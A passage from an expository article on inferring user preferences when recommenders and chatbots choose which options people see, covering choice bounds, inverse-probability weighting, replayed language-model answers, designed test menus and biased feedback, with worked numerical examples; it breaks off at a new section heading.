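The proof constructs such a population from one invented group for each combination of menu and choice in the record. For example, 45 percent of users saw the longer feed and ordered from Aki, so the population includes a group of that size whose favorite restaurant is Aki and who see the longer feed. They will order from Aki, as in the record. Together, the groups make up the whole population, and each menu and each choice occurs as often as in the record. No one contradicts their ranking, because each person sees only one menu. The construction works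 whatever the percentages are.

Tomlinson and colleagues had already proved a similar result for people who each have their own fixed utilities and choose according to the logit formula. They also showed that one popular model of how the menu affects people's preferences (context effects) is mathematically equivalent to a model that uses the menu as a description of the person. Such a model can predict choices well without establishing whether Chiyo makes people want Aki or only appears in the feeds of people who already do.

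Violations of regularity or IIA are evidence against stable preferences only if the analyst has reason to believe that menus were unrelated to tastes. The same condition applies to Suleymanov's field method, which treats a violation of IIA as a sign that an AI agent has preferences of its own. A fully loyal agent could produce the same violation if it serves many people whose menus depend on their tastes.

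The theorem covers records in which each person appears once. A log that follows the same person over time can still provide evidence. If someone orders from Aki when all three restaurants are available and from Bella Napoli when only Aki and Bella Napoli are, no single ranking explains both orders, however the platform chose the feeds. But if the person's tastes vary and the recommender can predict how, say from the time of day, a rational person could have placed both orders.

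### Bounds that need no model of the recommender

We can't use the record to test whether people are rational, but if we assume they are, we can still use it to narrow down what they would choose. Wang's estimand is the share of all users who would choose an option if everyone saw the same menu. To bound this share, an analyst needs to know how often each menu appeared and what people chose from it. Many datasets include this information, but analysts usually discard it.

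The bounds follow from two rules.

- **Lower bound.** Count everyone who chose the option from a menu that contained all the options of interest. Someone who picked Aki from three restaurants would also pick it from two of them.
- **Upper bound.** Start from 100 percent and subtract everyone who chose one of the rival options when the option was available. Someone who passed over Aki for Bella Napoli would not choose Aki from any menu that includes both.

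We start with the menu of Aki and Bella Napoli. Five percent of all users chose Aki from the short feed and 45 percent chose it from the long one, so at least 50 percent prefer Aki. Another 45 percent chose Bella Napoli from the short feed and 5 percent from the long one, so at most 100 − 50 = 50 percent prefer Aki. The share who prefer Aki is therefore exactly 50 percent.

For the menu of all three restaurants, only the 45 percent who chose Aki from the long feed count toward the lower bound. The 5 percent who chose it from the short feed had no chance to order from Chiyo and might prefer it. The upper bound is again 50 percent, because the same people passed over Aki for Bella Napoli, and nobody chose Chiyo. The same rules give ranges for the other two restaurants:

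| Restaurant | Share of orders on the long feed | Share if everyone saw the long feed |
|---|---|---|
| Aki | 90% | 45% to 50% |
| Bella Napoli | 10% | 5% to 50% |
| Chiyo | 0% | 0% to 50% |

Nobody who saw Chiyo ordered from it, but half of all users never saw it, so up to half might order from it. Wang proves that the bounds are sharp, meaning every value in each range fits the record and the assumption of fixed rankings, so no further analysis of the same data could narrow them.

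The assumption of fixed rankings already rules out the apparent decoy effect, although Wang describes these bounds as doing so. If rankings are fixed, adding Chiyo can never raise the share of the population that chooses Aki. A real decoy effect on a platform that assigned feeds by coin flip would produce the same record of 10 and 90 percent. The analyst can distinguish a real decoy effect from an apparent one only by finding out how the platform assigned the feeds.

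The bounds are also unusually narrow in this example because every user saw both Aki and Bella Napoli and chose one of them. For any two options, Wang's formula gives a range as wide as the share of people who either did not see both or chose neither. If the health chatbot shows the plain and clinical answers together to 20 percent of the people who ask about the painkiller, the range for the share who would choose the clinical one is 80 percentage points wide, however many people ask. For two options that never appear on the same menu, the range is 0 to 100 percent.

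Menus that the learner rarely shows cause the same difficulty. Suppose the delivery platform gave the long feed to only 2 percent of users, still with nine sushi lovers for every pizza lover. Aki's share on that menu could then be anything from 1.8 to 50 percent, and Chiyo's anything from 0 to 98 percent. A shop with thousands of products will learn almost nothing from bounds like these about most pairs of products.

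### Measuring how strongly the menus were selected

The same calculation indicates how closely the platform matched feeds to tastes. Wang defines the steering probability as the chance that someone who would choose a given option from a menu sees that menu. It equals the share of all users who both saw the menu and chose the option, divided by the share who would choose it if everyone saw the menu.

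For Aki on the long feed, this is 45 percent divided by something between 45 and 50 percent, which gives between 90 and 100 percent. If feeds were unrelated to tastes, it would be 50 percent, because half of all users got the long feed. Even 90 percent is well above that, so if rankings are fixed, we can conclude without knowing the algorithm that the platform favored people who prefer Aki when it assigned the long feed.

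The steering probability is not always informative. For Bella Napoli on the long feed, it is 5 percent divided by something between 5 and 50 percent, so it could be anywhere from 10 to 100 percent. That range includes 50, so this figure alone does not establish any selection. If the decoy effect were real, a high steering probability would be a false alarm, because the calculation attributes every difference between menus to selection.

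### Exact answers from several markets

Data from several cities can replace the ranges with exact answers if the platform uses the same rule for assigning feeds in every city, and if a person's chance of seeing a menu depends only on which option they would choose from it.

Write s for the chance that someone who prefers Aki to Bella Napoli gets the short feed, and t for the chance that someone with the opposite preference gets it. In the first city, 5 percent of users see the short feed and order from Aki. If this is a fraction s of all the people who prefer Aki, then the share who prefer Aki is 0.05/s. Likewise, the share who prefer Bella Napoli is 0.45/t. Everyone prefers one or the other, so

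0.05/s + 0.45/t = 1.

Wang's second city has different tastes. There, 6 percent of users see the short feed and order from Aki, and 36 percent see it and order from Bella Napoli, so

0.06/s + 0.36/t = 1.

The only solution is s = 0.1 and t = 0.9. The share who prefer Aki is therefore 0.05/0.1 = 50 percent in the first city and 0.06/0.1 = 60 percent in the second. The raw data from the second city would have been very misleading, because Aki gets only 14 percent of the orders from the short feed. A menu with three options has three unknown chances, so it requires three cities. The mix of tastes must also differ enough between cities that no equation follows from the others.

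Wang notes that the method fails if the platform uses different rules in different cities, for example because it runs a separate A/B test in each. Suppose the second city assigns feeds by coin flip. Then 30 percent of its users see the short feed and order from Aki, and 20 percent see it and order from Bella Napoli. An analyst who still assumes a common rule would solve

0.05/s + 0.45/t = 1 and 0.30/s + 0.20/t = 1,

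and get s = t = 0.5. The analyst would conclude that neither city selects menus and that only 10 percent of people in the first city prefer Aki, when the true figure is 50 percent. The two equations contain no sign of the error. A third city that used the original rule could reveal it. In Wang's third city the figures are 3 and 63 percent, and with s = t = 0.5 the shares would add up to 132 percent. The coin flip is useful within the second city, however, where the raw shares are now correct.

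The other condition is hard for a good recommender to meet. Two people might both pick Aki from the short feed, even though one of them likes Chiyo more than Aki. A platform looking for Chiyo's customers would want to give that person the long feed more often, but the condition requires it to give both people the short feed equally often. Wang's theory also doesn't cover feeds that change what people like, or feeds that update after every order, where the rule changes from day to day.

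### Correcting for selection with data about people

Wang's methods use no information about individual users, but most platforms have some. Tomlinson and colleagues begin with two cases that need no correction. The share of people who choose an option from a menu equals the population average if menus don't depend on the person, or if everyone has the same choice probabilities. Menu selection therefore biases this share only when people's tastes differ, and differing tastes are the reason companies build recommenders.

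One correction is reweighting. The analyst estimates each person's chance, given their characteristics, of seeing the menu they saw, and weights their choice by the inverse of that chance. Suppose the delivery platform recorded whether each user's past orders were mostly sushi or pizza. The 50 sushi lovers with the short feed had a 10 percent chance of getting it, so each counts as 10 people, for a total of 500. The 450 pizza lovers with the short feed had a 90 percent chance, so each counts as 1.11 people, also for a total of 500. Aki's reweighted share is 50 percent, the correct figure.

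The method works only if people with the same recorded characteristics have the same chances of seeing each menu, an assumption Tomlinson and colleagues call choice set ignorability. It also requires overlap for whole menus rather than single options. The analyst must estimate the chances of seeing each menu correctly, which is difficult because the number of possible menus grows exponentially with the number of items.

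Another correction, an example of regression controls, is to include the characteristics in the utility formula, so that a model can learn that people with a history of sushi orders prefer sushi. The analyst does not need to know how the platform assigned menus, but the characteristics must capture all the differences in people's preferences that affect their choices, and the formula must be right. If these conditions hold, the method recovers each person's choice probabilities, not just the population average. They are harder to meet than the requirement to know how menus were assigned, because a company can look up what its algorithm used, while nobody has a complete list of what determines people's tastes. Analysts can combine the two corrections, but the estimates become noisier.

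Tomlinson and colleagues tested both corrections on simulated choices from 20 items. As the simulated recommender matched menus more closely to tastes, standard models got better at predicting new choices from the same recommender and worse at predicting choices from random menus. Reweighting helped models without context effects predict choices from random menus. A model with both the right characteristics and the right formula did well without reweighting.

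If a platform has no useful data on people's characteristics, the menus may contain information about their tastes. Tomlinson and colleagues grouped online shopping sessions by the products viewed and fitted a separate logit model to each group. These models fitted the purchases much better than a standard mixture model with the same number of groups, which estimates differences in taste from the purchases alone. The approach can't predict the choices of new people. The shoppers also built their own menus by browsing, so the result may not hold for menus that an algorithm selects.

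### San Francisco commuters and Expedia hotels

The best evidence that menu selection has misled researchers comes from two surveys of how people in San Francisco travel to work and to the shops. Researchers often use them to test models of context effects. Among 1,661 commuters who could drive alone, share a ride or take public transit, 72 percent drove alone. Among 829 who could also cycle, 83 percent drove alone. Taken literally, these figures would mean that having the option to cycle makes people more likely to drive alone.

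But these menus were not random. The researchers who prepared the data had inferred each person's options from their survey answers. For example, they listed driving only for people with a license and a car in the household, and walking only for people with less than four miles to travel. Tomlinson and colleagues therefore measured how much context effects improved a model's fit, before and after including personal characteristics. The table gives the improvement in log-likelihood, a standard measure of fit:

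| Data | Gain from context effects without personal data | Gain with personal data |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, travel to work | 85 | 20 |
| San Francisco, shopping trips | 96 | 29 |
| Expedia hotel bookings | 2,345 | 2,294 |

In both San Francisco surveys, the remaining gain is not statistically significant at the 5% level (p = 0.08 for work and 0.36 for shopping). Most of the apparent evidence for context effects disappears once the model accounts for who the travelers are, though this doesn't prove that there are no such effects.

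For the hotel bookings, the personal data made almost no difference. Either the context effects are real, or facts such as the number of children and the length of the stay don't describe people's taste in hotels well enough. Tomlinson and colleagues think the second explanation is very likely. Because these facts are probably more informative about which hotels Expedia would show, the researchers also tried reweighting.

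After reweighting, a high price counted much less against a hotel in all four models. One suggested explanation is that Expedia already shows people hotels that match the location and star rating they want, so the hotels on a list are similar apart from price, and people pick the cheapest. A model trained on these choices without reweighting gives too much weight to price, and would wrongly predict that people shown a random list would book a cheap hotel in a bad location.

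Reweighting also raised the log-likelihood of the simplest model from −839,499 to −786,653, a gain of almost 53,000. Before reweighting, the best and worst models differed by only about 3,500. Tomlinson and colleagues conclude that the adjusted choices are much more consistent with utility maximization. But reweighting also changes which searches count most, which makes the comparison weaker evidence than it seems. Any model would fit better if the weights happened to be larger for short lists or for searches with an obvious best hotel.

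The Expedia data allow a partial check of the finding on price. Greminger (2022), in *Trade-Offs Between Ranking Objectives*, reports that Expedia listed the hotels in random order in about 30 percent of the searches. *Sequential Search Models* (2021) fitted the same model to both kinds of search in the four largest destinations. Dividing its estimates by the price coefficient gives the value of each feature in dollars per night:

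| | Random order | Expedia's order |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of $100 on utility | −0.26 | −0.71 |
| Value of one more star | $71 | $54 |
| Value of one more point for location | $40 | $56 |
| Value of one more point in reviews | −$33 | $48 |
| Searches that ended in a booking | 6% | 88% |

The price coefficient is much smaller under random order, as Tomlinson and colleagues would predict. But the coefficients for stars, location and reviews are also smaller or negative, which could just mean that choices from a random list are noisier. The dollar values avoid this problem, and they show that under random order price matters less compared with stars but more compared with location. The booking rates, 6 and 88 percent, differ so much that the two samples probably contain different kinds of searches. The check therefore supports the direction of the price result but not its size.

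Even when the list is in random order, we don't fully know which options a person saw. Greminger notes that the data don't record how far people scrolled. Someone who booked the third hotel may never have seen the thirtieth, so the recorded menu can be longer than the one the person considered. A learner that orders the list influences which options people see, even if it never removes any. This is also a problem for Wang's bounds, which assume that people saw the options they passed over.

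### When the learner's inputs are missing

Reweighting requires a record of everything that influenced the menu. A company should have one, because its own software selected the menu. *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* (Merkov, Rohde and colleagues, 2025), written by researchers at the online advertising company Criteo, shows how ordinary engineering can lead companies to ignore that information.

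In one simulation, a team adds a second user characteristic to its recommender, then drops it because it is too much trouble to maintain. The next model ignores that characteristic but trains on a log from the day when the characteristic still influenced recommendations. The click rate falls when this model goes live. It recovers the following day because each model trains only on the previous day's log, and the characteristic no longer influenced the recommendations in that log.

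An A/B test can prolong the damage. Suppose version A ignores the characteristic, version B uses it, and both train on a shared log. Version A keeps learning from recommendations that B selected using information A doesn't have, so its click rate stays low for as long as the test runs. The company would overestimate how much the characteristic helps, because sharing the log makes version A worse. Training each version on its own log solves the problem but leaves each with less data.

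Sometimes the log omits the recommender's inputs, and analysts estimate the chance of each recommendation from how often it appeared overall. *Offline Recommender System Evaluation under Unobserved Confounding* (Jeunen and London, 2023) shows that this can favor the wrong option. In its setup, each user sees one item. A mainstream item pleases 70 percent of any group, while a niche item pleases all of its fans and nobody else. Suppose 40 percent of users are fans, and the recommender shows each person the better item for them 90 percent of the time. Of all users, 36 percent are fans who see the niche item and 6 percent are non-fans who see it, so it pleases 36/42, or 86 percent, of the people who see it. If everyone saw the same item, the niche item would please only 40 percent of users, while the mainstream item would please 70 percent.

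Reweighting by the true chances gives the correct 40 percent. But if the company knows only that the niche item appeared 42 percent of the time, every person who saw it gets the same weight. The estimate then remains 86 percent, and the company would wrongly choose the niche item over the mainstream one. A standard check is whether the weights average 1 across the log. Here they do, since 42 percent of users have a weight of 1/0.42 and the rest have a weight of zero. Jeunen and London prove that weights estimated in this way always pass this check, however strong the confounding.

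If the learner records the probability of each menu when selecting it, the company does not need to estimate those probabilities later. For chatbots, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend going further and randomly assigning prompts and pairs of answers across a representative group of people.

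## Using the learner's own randomness to identify preferences

A company can avoid much of the difficulty with selected menus if its software chooses options partly at random and records the probabilities. Many systems already have the randomness, because chatbots sample their words and recommenders try out items they have little data on. But ordinary logs rarely contain what an analyst needs to use it, chiefly the assignment probability, which is the chance that the learner would show a given option to a given person.

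### Inverse-probability weighting

Suppose 1,000 people ask the health chatbot about the painkiller, and 100 of them have medical training. The chatbot shows each person one answer and asks whether it helped. It picks the clinical answer with probability 0.8 for trained people and 0.1 for everyone else. The estimand is the share of all 1,000 people whom the clinical answer would help.

| | People | Chance of clinical answer | Saw it | It helped | Helped ÷ chance |
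|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 100 | 0.8 | 80 | 72 | 90 |
| Untrained | 900 | 0.1 | 90 | 36 | 360 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 170 | 108 | 450 |

The answer helped 108 of the 170 people who saw it, or 64 percent. Dividing each success by the probability of seeing the answer gives 450 out of 1,000, or 45 percent. This is correct, since the answer helps 90 percent of trained people and 40 percent of the others. In the notation of Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments*, the estimate for option w is

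Q̂(w) = (1/T) Σ 1{Wₜ = w} · Yₜ / eₜ(w),

where T is the number of people, Wₜ is what person t saw, Yₜ is the outcome, and eₜ(w) is the assignment probability. The term 1{Wₜ = w} is 1 if the person saw w and 0 otherwise. This is the reweighting from the restaurant example, with recorded probabilities instead of estimated ones. The company doesn't need to know who has medical training, as long as it recorded each person's probability.

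The method becomes unreliable when the chatbot almost always shows the same answer. If untrained people see the clinical answer with probability 0.001, each one who sees it counts as 1,000 people. About 70 percent of the time, it is shown to none of the untrained people it would help, and the estimate is about 9 percent. Otherwise the estimate is about 109 percent or more. The estimates still average 45 percent over many repetitions, but the company has only one log. To get the same precision as with a probability of 0.1, the company would need about 100 times as many untrained users.

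Hadad and colleagues also describe a version that starts from a prediction of each outcome and weights only the prediction error. It stays unbiased even if the predictions are bad, because the assignment probabilities are known. Good predictions reduce the variance for untrained users in this example by about 40 percent, but that helps little when the weights are 1,000. If an assignment probability is exactly zero, overlap fails and collecting more data does not help.

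### How engineering corrupts the record

The simulations by Merkov and colleagues in the previous section illustrated that a model can safely leave out a user characteristic only if past recommendations did not depend on it. Dividing work between teams easily violates this condition.

Suppose a shop wants to recommend the product most likely to sell, so it multiplies the chance of a click by the chance of a sale after a click. One team predicts clicks from browsing history, and another predicts sales from location. The sales team has good reason to use fewer inputs, because sales only follow clicks and it therefore has less data. But the recommendations now depend on both browsing history and location, so each team trains on a log in which an input missing from its own model affected what people saw. This confounds both models, even though each looks sound to the team that built it.

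Merkov and colleagues recommend fitting one model with all the inputs. If the live system has to be simpler, the company can search for the simple rule that does best according to the full model. This takes more computing and makes teams depend on each other. Recording the final probability of each recommendation also avoids the confounding, but the weighted estimates can be very noisy.

### Why simple averages from adaptive systems are too low

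Most recommenders show an option more often after it does well. This biases the option's average score even if all users are alike. Suppose an answer helps half of the people who read it, and its score is the share of its readers so far that it helped. The recommender shows it to one person, and then to a second person with probability 90 percent if it helped the first and 10 percent if it did not. After a good start, the final score averages 77.5 percent, because a second reader often brings it down. After a bad start, it averages 2.5 percent, because there is rarely a second reader to bring it up. The scores of a thousand such answers would average about 40 percent, although each answer helps 50 percent of readers.

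Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) prove in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* that this downward bias occurs under quite general conditions. Inverse-probability weighting removes it. In the example, the company multiplies the second reader's rating by 1/0.9 or 1/0.1, depending on how likely that reader was to see the answer, and always divides the total by two, however many people saw it. The weighted scores average 50 percent, but a single score can be as high as 500 percent. Hadad and colleagues show that such estimates don't follow a bell curve even in very long experiments, so the usual confidence intervals are unreliable. They correct this by giving less weight to periods when the option was unlikely to appear.

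That correction assumes people's responses don't change over time. *Design-based theory for causal inference from adaptive experiments* (2026) simulates 200 people whose outcomes rise steadily, with the better option improving faster. Plain inverse-probability weighting remained unbiased, but the adjusted version was noticeably biased. The adjustment gives more weight to periods when an option was common, and outcomes in those periods were not typical. A company whose users' tastes are shifting may therefore have to accept the plain estimate's wider spread.

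Wang, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference*, calculate the bias for a family of algorithms that includes UCB1. UCB1 adds a bonus to each option's average so far, with larger bonuses for options shown less often, and shows the option with the highest total. For two equally good answers that each help half of readers, the main term of their formula gives a bias of about 0.07 standard errors after 1,000 showings and 0.05 after a million. The bias is small here, but more data barely reduces it relative to the remaining uncertainty. A larger bonus for rarely shown options reduces it faster but also shows people worse options more often. Inverse-probability weighting can't be used with UCB1, because the algorithm involves no randomness, so most assignment probabilities are zero.

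### Logging one answer that could have appeared

A chatbot rarely writes the same text twice, and any particular text has a tiny probability, so weighting whole answers does not work. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (Athey, Imbens and Ji, 2026) proposes comparing kinds of answers instead. For each interaction, the company logs one item that could have appeared but did not, and its probability relative to the item shown.

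Suppose the chatbot drafts two answers to each question, and a selection step picks one at random. The company records whether each draft is clinical or plain. Athey and colleagues call each interaction a micro experiment, since it is an experiment on one person with a pair of texts that may never occur again. They define a pseudo-treatment D:

- D is positive if the person saw a clinical draft and the other draft was plain.
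- D is negative if the person saw a plain draft and the other was clinical.
- D is zero if both drafts were of the same kind, and the analyst drops the pair.

If the draft is selected by a fair coin flip, D is +1 for the clinical draft and −1 for the other, and the effect of showing the clinical draft is the average outcome when D is +1 minus the average when D is −1. If the probabilities are unequal, D keeps its sign but its size becomes 1/(2P), where P is the probability of selecting the draft the person saw. The effect is then the average of 2DY, where Y is the outcome.

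In this invented example, 1,000 people get one draft of each kind. Half of them have medical training, and the selection step favors clinical drafts for those people and plain drafts for the rest:

| | People | It helped | P | Helped ÷ P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, saw clinical | 400 | 360 | 0.8 | 450 |
| Trained, saw plain | 100 | 80 | 0.2 | 400 |
| Untrained, saw clinical | 100 | 40 | 0.2 | 200 |
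| Untrained, saw plain | 400 | 240 | 0.8 | 300 |

Clinical drafts helped 80 percent of the people who saw them, and plain drafts helped 64 percent. This raw comparison wrongly favors the clinical drafts. After weighting, always showing the clinical draft would help 65 percent of people, and always showing the plain one would help 70 percent.

The log does not have to record who is trained. The chatbot may also have used hidden information about the user when it wrote the two drafts, since both come from the same interaction. But the final choice between them must have been random, with known probabilities. If the selection step always picks the draft with the higher score, the unshown draft could never have appeared, and logging it does not help.

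Athey and colleagues suggest using the same idea to compare two language models. The company sends each prompt to both models, shows the user one answer at random, and asks for a rating. Users then don't have to read and compare two long answers.

### Replaying a language model

Many chatbots write only one answer, but the company can run the same model again on the same prompt to get another answer that the user could have seen. If it draws one extra answer this way, the user was equally likely to have seen either one, so P is one half and no weights are necessary. Athey and colleagues suggest calculating P from the probabilities that the model assigns to the two texts. That is right if the system fixed the two candidates in advance and then chose between them in proportion to those probabilities, but it would introduce a bias if the second answer was drawn afterward.

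Pairs from a single extra draw mostly come from prompts on which the model often writes both kinds of answer. To count all prompts equally, the company needs the probability that the model writes a clinical answer to each prompt. It can then weight every interaction by the inverse of the probability of the kind of answer shown, even if the extra draw gave the same kind of answer.

This probability is easy to estimate, but its inverse is harder. Suppose the true probability is 0.2, and the estimate is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3. The estimate is right on average, but the weights are 10 and 3.3, which average 6.7 instead of 5. Athey and colleagues avoid this bias by letting the number of replays vary. The company reruns the prompt until the kind of answer the user saw has come up r times. If this takes N runs, N/r is on average exactly 1/P. With P = 0.2 and r = 5, it takes 25 runs on average.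 They recommend an r between 5 and 10.

Some prompts almost always produce the same kind of answer. Athey and colleagues drop them because they require many replays and produce huge weights. If the company keeps only prompts for which each kind of answer has at least a 10 percent chance, no true weight exceeds 10, and with r = 5 the average number of runs per prompt is at most 50. Trimming changes the estimand, which now covers only prompts where each kind of answer was reasonably likely. The company may therefore learn little about the users to whom the chatbot tailors its answers most strongly.

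Replays are valid only if they use the same model version, instructions, user context and sampling settings as the original answer. Athey and colleagues propose a calibration check. For example, among prompts where 30 percent of replays are clinical, about 30 percent of users should have seen a clinical answer. If 50 percent did, the replays don't match the live system.

The check can miss errors that cancel out. Suppose the live chatbot remembers past conversations, but the replays omit that memory and produce clinical answers half the time for everyone. In the example above, half of the users saw a clinical answer, so the replays would pass the check. But every interaction would get the same weight, and the company would again conclude that clinical answers help 16 percentage points more people. Repeating the check within groups of users, such as people who have asked medical questions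 before, would reveal the problem.

### What each estimator recovers

Athey and colleagues compare their method with common alternatives in a model of a lending website. A recommender picks two pitches for each respondent and shows one at random, and the respondent approves the loan or not. In a simplified version, the chance of approval is

α + β·(concreteness) + γ·(story emphasis) + η·(taste for concreteness) + ψ·(hidden trait).

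The first two features describe the pitch, and the taste and the trait describe the respondent. The recommender shows more concrete pitches to people who like concreteness and may also choose pitches based on the hidden trait.

The following numbers are invented to show how large the errors can be. One unit of concreteness raises approval by 2 percentage points, and one unit of story emphasis raises it by 3. Each additional unit of concreteness comes with half a unit more story emphasis. The taste and the trait each raise approval by 5 points per unit. People who see a pitch one unit more concrete have 0.4 units more of the taste and 0.2 units more of the trait. Among people with the same taste, the difference in the trait is 0.25 units. In 40 percent of pairs, the two pitches are equally concrete and the approval rate is 30 percent. In the rest, the pitches differ by one unit of concreteness.

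| Analysis | Calculation | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Shown and unshown pitches, ties dropped | 2 + 0.5 × 3 | 3.5 points |
| The same, with ties counted as zero | 0.6 × 3.5 | 2.1 points |
| The same, treating each tie as a showing of the less concrete pitch | 2.1 − (0.4/0.5) × 30 | −21.9 points |
| Regression on the shown pitch only | 3.5 + 0.4 × 5 + 0.2 × 5 | 6.5 points |
| The same, controlling for taste | 3.5 + 0.25 × 5 | 4.75 points |

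Controlling for the known taste removes the error from that taste but not the error from the hidden trait. Comparing pitches within a pair removes both errors, because the same respondent could have seen either pitch.

Recommender engineers often compare successes with "negative examples" instead. One version compares only the approved pitches with their unshown partners. This doesn't recover the effect even when the display is random, because approval happens after the person sees the pitch. Another version compares approved pitches with random ones from the catalog and assumes the random ones would have failed. The result then depends heavily on which pitches the recommender chose to show.

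Unshown pitches also allow a placebo test, because a pitch nobody saw can't affect approval. If an unshown pitch's concreteness still predicts approval after accounting for the pitch shown, the recommender must have matched pitches to people, or some other feature of the pitches is involved. Controlling for known tastes removes this association only if those tastes explain all of it.

### The effect of content as the system produces it

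In the example, the within-pair estimate is 3.5 points, of which concreteness alone adds 2 and the story emphasis that accompanies it adds 1.5. Athey and colleagues include such accompanying differences in their estimand, which is the average effect of showing the more concrete of the two pitches as the deployed system writes them.

This is the right quantity for a company that wants to pick the more concrete draft more often. It can mislead a company that rewrites its instructions to ask for concreteness, because the new pitches may not emphasize the story as much. It can also cause errors in a reward model that attributes the effect of story emphasis to concreteness. To separate the two effects, the analyst can use pairs that differ in concreteness but have the same story emphasis. If the system always changes both together, no such pairs exist, and the separate effect of concreteness is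 not identified. Even in such pairs, other unmeasured features may differ.

Athey and colleagues derive these results mathematically and illustrate them with simulations. The method's success with a real chatbot would depend mostly on how accurately the company can log or replay its choices.

### Menus designed to tell options apart

Random choice between two answers can't establish how people would choose from longer menus, where an option's share depends on what else is available. Yu, Ma and Zhao (2026), in *Experimental Assortments for Choice Estimation and Nest Identification*, ask which menus a company should test. They give this example of a drinks shop:

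| Drinks sold | Day 1, full menu | Day 2, no milk or boba | Day 3, no apple juice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple juice | 200 | 240 | – |
| Orange juice | 100 | 120 | 200 |
| Milk | 100 | – | 120 |
| Boba | 100 | – | 120 |

When a shop takes apple juice off the menu, its sales of orange juice double, while sales of milk and boba rise by only 20 percent. The two juices are therefore close substitutes. But we can't tell whether milk and boba are close substitutes for each other, because the shop always offered both or neither. Yu and colleagues prove that more days with the same menus would not help.

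The design gives each option a binary code, such as 00 for apple juice, 01 for orange juice, 10 for milk and 11 for boba. For each digit position, the shop offers one menu of the drinks with a 1 there and another of the drinks with a 0. That makes four test menus: milk and boba, apple and orange juice, orange juice and boba, and apple juice and milk. Any two codes differ in at least one digit, so for any pair of drinks, each appears on a menu without the other. The number of test menus grows slowly, from 4 for 4 options to 6 for 8 and 14 for 72. The shop also offers the full menu for comparison.

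Yu and colleagues prove that these menus are enough to identify all groups of close substitutes if choices follow a nested logit model. This model relaxes IIA by letting options in the same group compete more strongly with each other, as the plain answer and its reworded copy did. In simulations, the designed menus reduced prediction error by up to 16.9 percent compared with the same number of random menus. When the fitted model was wrong and data were plentiful, hundreds of different random menus sometimes did better.

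Dream11, an Indian fantasy sports platform, tested the design for 21 days on 70 million users. Half saw every type of contest, and each user in the other half saw one of 14 menus that left out about half of the 72 contest types. The estimated groups predicted choices better than groups based on the contests' listed features. One group included two contests with very different entry fees and prize pools, but both gave prizes to half of the contestants and paid out 83 percent of the fees. The company would have had trouble guessing that users treat these contests as substitutes.

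If a company assigns such menus at random, it doesn't need the bounds from the previous section, and violations of regularity and IIA become informative again.

### When most people give no feedback

Randomizing what people see doesn't correct for differences in who leaves feedback. Suppose users are satisfied with 800 of 1,000 interactions, and they leave feedback on 1 percent of the satisfying interactions and 5 percent of the others. The company gets 8 thumbs-up and 10 thumbs-down, so the satisfaction rate in its log is 44 percent, although the true rate is 80 percent.

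More interactions would not correct this, because very different situations produce the same counts:

| Satisfied users | Response rate if satisfied | Response rate if dissatisfied | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 5% | 8 | 10 |
| 44% | 1.8% | 1.8% | 8 | 10 |
| 20% | 4% | 1.25% | 8 | 10 |

Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, group interactions by topic, estimate satisfaction within each topic, and weight the topics by their share of all interactions instead of their share of feedback. The basic version of this correction assumes that, within a topic, satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to respond. Their preferred version drops this assumption but requires a rough prior estimate of the response rates. It also assumes that, within a topic, nothing else related to quality affects who responds.

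They tested the method on about 10,000 interactions from UltraFeedback, with simulated feedback and GPT-4's scores treated as the truth. True satisfaction was 62.5 percent. The raw feedback put it at 26 percent, the basic version of the method at 36 percent, and the preferred version at 55 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 38 to 72. However, the simulation suited the method's assumption that dissatisfied users respond about 2.5 times as often as satisfied ones, since the median ratio in the simulation was about 3.2. When the two groups responded equally often, the method's error was 12.5 points, compared with 2.5 for the raw feedback.

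In the invented example, the estimated share of satisfied users depends heavily on this ratio. The odds that a user is satisfied equal thumbs-up divided by thumbs-down, here 0.8, times the ratio of dissatisfied users' response rate to satisfied users' response rate. The true ratio of 5 gives odds of 4 to 1, or 80 percent, while Morandi and Viswanathan's default of 2.5 gives 67 percent. They also offer a shortcut that sets the ratio from the feedback counts by assuming that half of users are satisfied. Here it gives a ratio of 10/8, or 1.25, so the estimate is the assumed 50 percent.

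The missing information has to come from outside the feedback log. If reliable judges assessed 200 randomly chosen interactions, the estimate would have a standard error of about 3 percentage points and would require no assumption about who clicks. Asking randomly chosen users directly would also help, but only if nearly all of them answered.

### What exploration costs users

Randomization shows some people options the company expects to be worse for them. In the first example, suppose the plain answer helps 60 percent of untrained people and the clinical one helps 40 percent. If the company shows the clinical answer to 10 percent of them, 2 fewer people out of every 100 get help. Showing it to 1 percent reduces the loss to 0.2 per 100, but the company needs about ten times as many users for the same precision, so the total number of people who lose out is about the same.

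Showing every item equally often can reduce clicks. *A Privacy Budgeting Framework for Online Experimentation* (2026) uses data from ZOZOTOWN, a Japanese fashion retailer that showed random items from a set of 80 to about 1.37 million visitors over seven days. The items' click rates ranged from 0.12 to 0.78 percent, a 6.5-fold difference. If the retailer had randomized only 10 percent of its recommendations, each item would have had at least a 0.125 percent chance of appearing, but the analysis would have counted some visitors 800 times each.

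Users can also benefit later from what the system learns. In a field experiment described in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), a platform changed how much celebrity content some users saw, and engagement rose after the intervention ended. The pattern suggests that the recommender had learned from users' responses. The share of celebrity content it recommended later rose by 1.1 to 1.7 percent among users who had seen a moderate amount before, and hardly changed among those who had seen the most.

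However, exploration burdens some users more than others. *Modeling User Exploration Saturation* (2026) finds that people with short histories stop benefiting from more exploration sooner than others do. A company can explore less with new users and still use inverse-probability weighting, as long as it records the probabilities it used and none of them is zero.

The learner should give some options a probability of zero. A health chatbot should not show anyone an answer that omits a dangerous drug interaction in order to learn how many people would click on it. Randomizing only among answers that experts consider safe and about equally good does users little harm, but the clicks then identify preferences only among those answers.

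## Instrumental variables for hidden causes of choice

A company can pick at random which of two answers to show, but it can't randomize everything it wants to learn about. For example, it may want to know whether length by itself increases approval, but nobody can lengthen an answer without changing something else about it. Economists have the same difficulty with prices, because markets set them. Their usual solution is an instrument, a variable that affects the outcome only through the exposure they are studying.

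### Storms and the price of fish

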